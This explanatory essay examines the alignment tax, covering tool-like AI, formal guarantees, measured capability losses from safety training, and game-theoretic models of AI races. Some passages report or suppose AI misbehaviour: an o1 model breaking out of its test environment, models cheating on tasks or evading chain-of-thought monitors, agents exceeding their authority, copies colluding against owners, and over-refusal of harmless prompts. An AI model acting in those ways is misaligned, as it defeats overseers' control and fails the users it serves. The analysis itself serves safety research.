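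The drawback is that people or other machines have to do everything except the thinking. This may be acceptable for medical research, because Scientist AI could suggest the most informative experiment and a laboratory could carry it out. The full design is also not very date-competitive, because developers would have to train it from scratch. The short-term plan is to adapt an existing model into a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

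Where people set that limit matters a great deal. If they allow any action with at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions right at the limit has about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A much stricter limit would block more harmless actions, a disadvantage that a rival's agent without a guardrail would not have.

Scientist AI is also easy to misuse. A user could ask what to do next to achieve some goal, do it, report what happened, and ask again. A short program could run this loop automatically, which would effectively make the system an agent. Bengio and colleagues call for security measures and laws to prevent such misuse.

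They also don't claim that their design would win a race. They write that global coordination is "the only solution" to the competition between companies and countries, and hope it would be easier to achieve if a safe system could provide many of AI's benefits. On Wei Dai's list, Scientist AI comes closest to the quality-of-life improver, but it also resembles the research assistant in some ways.

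### Formal guarantees

Another approach is to limit a system's capabilities to what developers can prove is safe. Such a proof, called a formal guarantee, shows mathematically that the system will never do some specified thing if certain assumptions are true. Unlike a test, it covers every situation that satisfies the assumptions, including ones nobody thought to try.

Suppose an opaque AI steers a drone that must not cross a fence. Engineers add a simple controller that brakes whenever the drone gets too close. A drone that flies at no more than 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so the controller starts braking 10 metres from the fence. The drone then cannot cross, whatever commands the AI gives, and the engineers do not need to understand the AI. The only capability lost is flying fast near the fence.

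The guarantee depends on its assumptions. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop and crosses the fence by 2.5 metres. The proof is still valid, but the engineers assumed stronger braking than the drone had. The proof also doesn't cover what the drone might do on its own side of the fence.

Proofs therefore replace interpretability best where people can define the harm precisely. Drexler mentions operating systems with mathematically proven security, which are possible because engineers can state exactly which parts of memory a program may use. A similar proof that an AI won't manipulate voters would need an exact definition of manipulation, which nobody has. To Bengio and colleagues, it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Guaranteeing that an AI will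 never do anything wrong would thus require specifying values in great detail, which the weaker system was supposed to avoid.

Scientist AI offers a different kind of guarantee. With more computing power, its answers should come closer to the single correct solution of its training objective, and its authors call this a hard safety guarantee in the limit. Every real system has limited computing power, so its answers will be approximations, and the authors treat the resulting errors as an important part of the research. The guarantee is a reason to expect the design to become safer as computing power increases, but it does not show that any particular system is safe.

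### Would agents replace tools?

Gwern makes two arguments that tools will lose to agents. The first is an economic argument about the people who have to approve a tool's advice, and the second is a technical argument that agents will be more intelligent.

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a human takes up half the time a share-trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only make the system twice as fast. A rival who removes the human avoids that limit. Human judgement may also stop adding enough to justify the delay. In chess tournaments where people could consult computers, human players at first improved on the machines' choices. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

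Chess and share trading suit this argument because both give quick, clear results. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects that "the pressure will always be there."

Most of the economic argument fails the deletion test because it depends on competition. Without rivals, a trader who keeps a human in the process merely trades more slowly. The appeal of convenience would remain, since people who ask for directions want to get somewhere, and many would be glad to let the car drive. The argument has held up well as a description of what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are now concentrating on general-purpose agents.

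The technical argument begins with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting does not help, and it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage would be.

Gwern gives examples from machine learning, many of which involve a system choosing its own data. Finding the exact point on a scale from 1 to 1,000 at which a material breaks takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the test points are picked at random, but only about 10 if each test is at the middle of the remaining range. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

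However, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's decisions about which part of an image to examine and how long to think about a problem. A system can make these decisions and still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because a person decides whether anything happens in the world. Even the search for the breaking point doesn't require an agent. A tool can print "test 500 next" and wait for a technician to run the test. It needs the same 10 tests as an agent but takes longer, so the agent's advantage here is speed rather than intelligence. A tool is still at a real disadvantage where learning takes millions of trials outside a simulation, as it may for a robot hand, because no technician could carry them all out.

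One reply to Gwern is that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict a fixed body of data, and that agency is a relatively small addition. The reply's example, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that training AI systems to be more effective also makes them more driven. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. One incident cannot show that training always has this effect. But if it usually does, developers will find it hard to build a highly capable tool even when they want one, and safer systems would have to be considerably less capable.

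### Many systems slightly better than humans

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith finds it plausible that large numbers of fast AI agents, each only somewhat smarter than a human, could deliver "tons of the benefits" people want from superintelligence. He thinks this would probably be notably safer.

His argument depends on how much of the work is thinking. Carlsmith points out that if experiments and construction are the main obstacles, superintelligence adds less to what somewhat-better-than-human systems can do. Amdahl's law applies again, this time in favor of the weaker system. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two spent on thinking and eight on trials and building a factory. An AI that thinks 10 times as fast as people reduces the total to 8.2 years, achieving 90% of the possible saving, and one that thinks 1,000 times as fast reduces it to just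 over 8.

A superintelligence might do better by finding a drug that needs fewer trials, and some problems may require more intelligence than any number of weaker systems can supply. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky's example that if all of Microsoft, or all of Brazil, had played a Go champion in 2000, they would probably not have done much better than their single best player. Trials and factories also would not delay work that is almost entirely thinking, such as writing software to break into computers.

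The approach also has risks. Bengio and colleagues observe that millions of copies of an AI could exchange information much faster than people can, so copying alone might give human-level systems superhuman abilities. A million slightly superhuman agents that cooperated against their owners would be a formidable opponent. Carlsmith's proposal still requires a way to make these systems safe, although each should be easier to understand and check than a superintelligence.

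### Can a weaker safe system protect anyone from a stronger unsafe one?

A weaker system's benefits are of little use if somebody else's stronger system takes over. Drexler argues that unaligned superintelligent agents "need not threaten world stability" if the world prepares for them. Defenders would use advanced AI services to design security measures and test them in simulated contests that favour the attacker. They would then deploy those measures with far greater resources than any attacker had, and watch for dangerous physical capabilities. He says that even a superintelligent agent would have no special power in a world already full of comparable abilities.

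But Drexler's defenders also have superintelligent services, along with more resources and time to prepare. He therefore gives a reason to think safe services could hold off an equally advanced agent, but he says less about a society that has deliberately stayed well behind. That society would have to make up for the lower quality of its systems with greater numbers and an early start. Bengio and colleagues doubt that peace lasts between very unequal parties, because it tends to depend on each side being able to hurt the other.

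Whether a less capable system is enough depends largely on the form of attack. Suppose a computer network has 100 independent flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. A defender who finds each flaw with 95% probability has less than a 1% chance of finding them all. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. A modest difference in skill can therefore decide whether an attacker who can find the remaining flaws gets in. Software is an exception when a correct proof rules out some kind of intrusion, because the proof holds against any attacker as long as its assumptions are true. Weaker defenders can use such proofs to withstand a stronger opponent, but there is no comparable proof that a population is immune to an engineered virus or to propaganda.

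The other difficulty is that a weaker system that is adequate against today's rivals may not stay adequate. When a plan does without superintelligent agents, Carlsmith asks whether people will eventually build them anyway, and what happens then. To stay adequate, the weaker system will need either an agreement that holds its rivals back or successors that improve as quickly as theirs do.

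## How much capability does safety cost today?

The alignment tax determines how far a safe system falls behind its rivals, and researchers have measured parts of it. If the tax is close to zero, safe designs can keep up with the best unsafe ones, and the competitiveness requirement rules out few safe designs. With a large tax, the requirement may rule out every design anyone knows how to make safe.

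Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. A performance tax is any loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

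These roughly match the performance, cost and date that Kokotajlo distinguishes, except in how they treat running costs. When a model needs extra computing power to regain lost performance, Leike counts this as a performance tax, while Kokotajlo would call the model less cost-competitive. By Leike's rule, generating four answers instead of one on a tenth of all tasks is a 30% tax. (He writes 40%, apparently because he counts the first answer too.)

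### Training on human feedback

Research on the tax began with chatbots. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. OpenAI later used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and the model got worse at some standard tests of translation and question answering. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. A later study by Lin and colleagues found similar losses, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even their best remedy left a slight loss.

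Users preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, because the original was not trained to help them. The performance tax was therefore strongly negative when measured by what users wanted.

Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He says most of this cost does not depend on the model's size. If alignment costs 10 units, the development tax is 10% for a model that costs 100 and 1% for one that costs 1,000. Such a tax would meet Christiano's strict standard, under which the share of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero. But Leike expects developers to hire larger alignment teams for more expensive models. The time-to-deployment tax fell from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three for later models, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

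### Reasoning models

The performance tax returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same base model. They trained each one on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, using either DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, or SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before responding. They then measured accuracy on mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

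On s1.1-32B, the main model tested, DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell from 63.40% to 32.49%, below the 40.76% the base model scored before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%. On another model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

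The other two taxes were tiny. Training s1.1-32B on eight processors took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. A developer could train a model far more carefully than that, so the study is weak evidence of how much capability must be lost to make a model safe. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this way of producing models. The 2025 survey goes further and includes in its definition of the tax that the loss will "inevitably" happen.

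More recent results vary greatly with the method. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that SafeChain lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by about 20%, even with extra reasoning examples in the training data. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, lowered accuracy by nearly 10% on two of the four models. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model write its own safety examples, so that training does not push it towards another model's style. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this gave better safety than a standard form of reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning and much less training time.

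Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to remove the tax by design. Training changes a model in small steps, each with a direction. Write *s* for the step that would most improve safety and *r* for the step that would most improve reasoning. If they conflict, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

**s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r**

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected step is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the step that would have harmed reasoning and keeps the rest. The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step, so small losses can still accumulate over a long training run.

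The table compares average scores before and after safety training. Scores from different studies are not comparable, because the tests differ.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.40 | 32.49 | −30.91 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.40 | 56.31 | −7.09 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.94 | 47.39 | +1.45 |
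| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | SAVeR² | 65.50 | 64.82 | −0.68 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | SAVeR² | 73.35 | 73.84 | +0.49 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | SAVeR² | 86.63 | 85.29 | −1.34 |

The last row is a single test of general knowledge, and the other rows are averages of several tests. The method raised the 7B model's average score on the safety tests from 44.03 to 92.80 and lowered its capability by less than a point.

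Averages can hide losses, however. The 7B model's score on one of two programming tests fell by 6 points, from 39.76 to 33.73, but the average hardly reflects this because it covers five tests and three of the others improved slightly. After safety training, the model also refused 47.67% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 4.67%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.33% but lowered safety by about 3 points. The 7B result in the table appears to come from the version that refused 47.67%, because the safety scores reported with it match that version's exactly. Users get no help when their harmless requests are refused, but the mathematics and programming tests don't measure this loss because they don't include such requests.

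The definition of the tax affects whether a study can find a benefit. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. Sun and colleagues count any improvement as a tax of zero. For their 14B model, the tax is −0.49 by the first definition and 0 by their own.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. That seems right for this kind of training. The large capability losses of 2025 came mostly from crude methods, and a more careful developer can probably teach a model to refuse harmful requests without much loss of reasoning ability.

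### Models that are readable by design

Developers give up far more capability if they want a model whose workings people can follow. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others and rarely has an obvious meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most connections to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

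The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. These parts were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The part that chooses the quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. People can understand it completely, but checking each of the three parts that the researchers studied closely took roughly a day of a researcher's time.

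Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run. On Leike's scale, that is a performance tax of 9,900% to 99,900%, in addition to a huge development tax. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think fundamental constraints will probably keep sparse models from ever being as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way will be infeasible.

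Other designs may carry a smaller penalty. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes models whose internal units act as readable detectors. Training too hard for readability turned some units into constants that carried no information, but a correction to the training restored both readability and quality. These models have 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3, and each was trained only once. The results suggest that the enormous penalty may come from sparsity rather than readability itself, but they are too limited to extrapolate to frontier systems.

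A readable model can also be useful without replacing the unreadable one. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model counted brackets and predicted from this that it would lose count in very long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. They also built "bridges" that translate between a sparse model's internal activity and an ordinary model's, and suggest training a sparse model only on important behaviour such as deception. A developer who used sparse models this way would pay for some extra research, but its commercial system would run as fast as before.

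### Keeping reasoning readable

Reading a model's chain of thought sacrifices much less capability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. It uses 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

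To find out what developers give up to make models easier to monitor, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. A smaller model that writes longer chains of thought can be similarly capable and is easier to monitor.

This approach takes more computing power at the time of use, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI also uses the term for the slight loss of capability compared with giving the larger model that extra computing power. The study is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capabilities on tasks similar to those used in training, and did not count the extra time users might wait for an answer.

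Asking follow-up questions after the model has answered also made its reasoning easier to monitor, and developers can reserve these questions for when something looks suspicious. If a follow-up doubles the computing power for an answer but only one answer in 50 needs it, total computing power rises by 2%. OpenAI has since released evaluation data and code, and added monitorability results to its published reports on models from o3 to GPT-5.4, which helps outsiders follow the trend.

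Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean sacrificing more capability than using that reasoning for monitoring does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies how flawed rewards can make reasoning less informative. It also lists other threats, such as developers training a model to satisfy the monitor or accidentally letting its reasoning affect its grade. Avoiding these mistakes mostly requires care, but avoiding latent reasoning, or neuralese, which isn't written as text, would mean giving up whatever performance it offers. OpenAI's monitorability tax does not include that loss, because every model in the comparison reasons in text.

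### What small taxes leave out

Nearly all the low figures come from training models to refuse harmful requests, which addresses a harm that developers can already observe and test for. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), severe risks must be handled differently, because developers can't wait to see them happen before deciding how to prevent them. If a future system might deceive its developers, making it safe may require much more than refusal training, and nobody has measured how much that would reduce its capability.

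Leike makes the same point about time. The fall from nine months to three is weak evidence about later models, because the existing techniques will stop working at some point. Once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, developers will want other AI systems to help evaluate them, and the tools for doing this well were still under development when he wrote.

A method with a low tax may also provide less safety than it seems to. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make an agent less safe than the model it started from. Tests usually measure whether a model refuses or complies, not whether it stays within the authority its user gave it. An agent that deletes an entire account when asked to tidy it could pass every refusal test. More generally, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that observed alignment does not reflect anything an evaluation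 fails to detect.

Capability tests can also miss losses. In experiments on three 7B models, *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) found that surface scores could improve while reasoning got worse, and warned that the problem might be harder at frontier scale. Most of the other measurements also come from small open models, although Sun and colleagues report only a small loss at 671 billion parameters.

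Today's figures are therefore good evidence that developers can use current safety training without losing too much capability, but weak evidence about systems powerful enough to take control from people, which are the main subject of necessity claims.

### Safety that customers pay for

A developer can recover the cost of safety work if customers want the result. InstructGPT is the clearest case, since alignment led people to prefer a small model to a much larger one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that people will spend more on safety as they use AI for more critical tasks, and that safety will become essential to making systems that act on their own useful. For example, a company that lets an agent make payments will pay extra for one that doesn't send money to the wrong account.

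According to the same essay, this may not be enough, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes. *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives another reason, describing safety from human extinction as a common good that no developer has enough incentive to provide. A customer benefits directly from an agent that sends payments to the right account, but gets only a tiny share of the benefit when a developer reduces everyone's risk of extinction.

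Some safety measures drive customers away. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses, and rivals with fewer restrictions became more popular. Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways. But the case shows why we can't infer from InstructGPT that all safety work attracts customers. Users liked InstructGPT's helpfulness, and the comparison didn't account for content restrictions.

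### Can the tax reach zero?

*There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* argues that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. Part of this follows by the same logic as Gwern's proof about agents and tools, since the best of all possible designs must be at least as good as the best safe one. But this proves only that requiring safety cannot improve on the best possible design, not that it must lead to a worse one, because the best design might be safe.

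Human feedback produced a negative tax in studies that compared an aligned model with the raw model it came from, which is not the best unsafe system anyone could build. A reckless rival can copy the training that makes a model helpful and leave out the restrictions, tests and human checks. Compared with that rival, the safe developer may still face a positive tax. The competitiveness requirement concerns the best unsafe system, so a negative tax against a raw model does not show that a safe system meets it.

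Human oversight is the most persuasive reason to expect a positive tax. Waiting for a person's approval is slower than letting an AI act at once, and the person has to be paid. Suppose an AI does a task for 10 cents and a reviewer on $60 an hour spends two minutes checking it. The check costs $2, a tax of 2,000%. This tax rises as AI gets cheaper. If the AI's price halves, the same $2 check is a tax of 4,000%.

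Developers can reduce this cost by reviewing fewer tasks. Checking one task in 100 adds an average of 2 cents per task, or 20% of the original price, but mistakes in the other 99 may go unnoticed. Developers also have to choose how much to test before release. Some testing improves the product, so it would be worthwhile even if they cared nothing about safety. Testing beyond that point delays the release and uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model.

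Other precautions involve the same tradeoff. Limiting an AI's internet access, money and computers reduces the damage it can do if something goes wrong, but also the good work it can do. An AI that strictly follows laws and customs will pass up some effective actions. These examples make a tax of exactly zero very unlikely for powerful systems that act in the world, but they don't show that the tax must be large. A system with a small tax may still keep up with unsafe ones.

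### How large a tax is too large?

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper model. He adds that developers would have a reason to avoid high taxes even without competitors, since weaker models are worth less to customers and each day of delay loses revenue. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise expects developers to adopt methods that cost little and are simple to add. The paper adds synthetic text about AI to the original training data and describes the effect on general capabilities as marginal.

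Leike reaches a very different answer for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If unaligned AI could do the research needed to align each new model for 1% of the cost of developing that model, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, for a total of only 11% of the development cost. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable, as long as it doesn't compound by growing much with each generation.

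The low end of the range for sparse models is a hundredfold penalty. At that penalty, research that would otherwise cost 1% as much as the new model would cost as much as the model itself. A well-funded project might accept that expense, but nobody has shown that sparse models could do the research at all. The same penalty would ruin a company that had to sell the models' answers. Delays are harder to fix with money, and Leike expects the time-to-deployment tax to matter even for research systems, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind.

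## Do races force developers to give up safety?

An alignment tax threatens a careful developer mainly when its rivals refuse to accept it. The competitiveness requirement is based on the assumption that they will refuse, and that the careful developer must then drop its precautions or lose its influence over what happens. Game theorists have worked out when competition would force this choice, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 is some evidence about whether it does.

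### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

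A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

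- **Undercut the leader.** The laggard wins, and its AI works with probability *s* − *D*, so it can expect about *s* − *D*.
- **Let the leader win.** The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, so it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.

The laggard is indifferent when *s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to

***s* = *D*/*e***

If the leader chooses a safety level above *D*/*e*, the laggard gains by undercutting it. The leader therefore chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

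When enmity is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. A lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

With the smaller lead, the leader can expect a payoff of only 0.2 and the laggard 0.1. They would get 1 and 0.5 if the laggard stood aside while the leader took every precaution. But if the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.9 and expect almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. The leader would then trim its precautions to get back in front, the laggard would trim again, and they would continue until the safety level fell to 0.2.

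In these units, complete safety reduces a team's capability by one unit, so a lead of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If researchers halve the alignment tax, the capability lost to safety, the same lead equals twice as many units, and the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Safety methods that reduce capability less therefore help in this model, even when the remaining loss is large.

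### More teams and better information

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
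|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capabilities, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows every capability** | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' have neither reason to cut precautions, so in this model the race is never more dangerous when teams lack this information than when they have it.

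Although more teams generally make the race more dangerous, they can make it slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

The finding about information depends on the details of the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn their rivals' capabilities compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. The paper finds that a race is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, and usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance makes victory much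 more likely.

All these models assume that coming first is worth a great deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that this may be false. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about customers and regulation, and these advantages often outweigh those of arriving first. A developer that expects to profit from second place has less reason to cut corners.

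### When is it rational to be careful?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat safety as a problem of cooperation. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, even though it goes on competing in every other way. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival doing the same. It is then rational to be careful if

***p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d***

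Here *a* is the company's payoff if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Five changes make caution more attractive: more trust in the rival, a larger benefit when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse result when both are careless.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to a race for superintelligence between the United States and China. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

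| Payoff to one state | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2. The version here follows their description.)

They call this a trust dilemma. Each state does better by racing if it expects the other to race, and by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. By the condition above, holding back is rational if 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice even for a state that trusted the other to hold back.

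Racing alone would have a payoff of only 2 because a state could win the race and still lose what it was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman start from what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The technology would also have to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow the government.

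The conclusion depends on these dangers being large and widely understood. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and are well informed, but they do not argue that real governments meet this description. Their payoff values are also only illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before it did the same.

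Their own example shows how a frightened state can still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or dominate the United States, outcomes it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will accept the 10% risk. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

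### Does the careless winner lose too?

These models differ mainly in what happens to a developer that wins by neglecting safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careless winner loses everything in a disaster, and this is the only reason any team takes precautions. If the winner instead kept a fifth of the prize even after a disaster that ruined everyone else, then with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. At that level, the laggard could win only by abandoning all precautions, which would leave it with a payoff of 0.2, the same as its expected payoff from letting the leader win.

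But making the careless winner lose is not enough to make the race safe, since the teams in the original model accept an 80% risk of disaster when the lead is only 0.1. Safety also depends on enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A developer that considers disaster ten times as bad as defeat has an enmity of 0.1, so a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

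Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, held a view of this kind. Katzke and Futerman recount that he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk a test igniting the atmosphere and ending humanity. Few people in a race may feel this strongly, and a developer that doubts the danger is real will act as if it could win carelessly and lose nothing.

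A safe developer's need to keep up also depends on who is harmed when a reckless one fails. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams that ignore safety develop AI faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. A careful team can benefit from such a setback, because the faster team may drop out. If carelessness always led to setbacks of this kind, safe developers would have less need to keep up with reckless ones. Losing control of an AI is different, because an AI that seizes power from its careless owner also seizes it from everyone else. The prospect of a shared disaster gives reckless developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect careful developers if the reckless ones ignore it.

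### Slowing down without an agreement

The models so far mostly treat safety as a single decision, but real developers can change pace as they watch one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

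Suppose, with invented numbers, that two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race at full speed, and that safety research moves at 60% of that speed. If both firms keep to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by only 6% a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms do better by slowing down only if that risk exceeds 4% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two patterns, only racing can last when the danger is low. When the danger is intermediate, either can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing is unstable because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival did not. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make restraint more likely, but even safety research that moves almost as fast as the firms does not rule out a race at intermediate levels of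 danger.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would find restraint easier. But a serious danger does not slow them down if they underestimate it, because their behaviour depends on the risk they believe they face.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can improve its systems internally before anyone sees the results, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman seem to find the opposite because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they need to give up. Firms that can respond to one another over time can use the same information to discourage cheating.

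Developers would still feel some pressure to hurry if they had no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives three reasons firms keep racing: they discount the future, they do not bear all the danger they create, and they want to win the contest. Only the third clearly disappears when the rivals are removed. The paper also describes a recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

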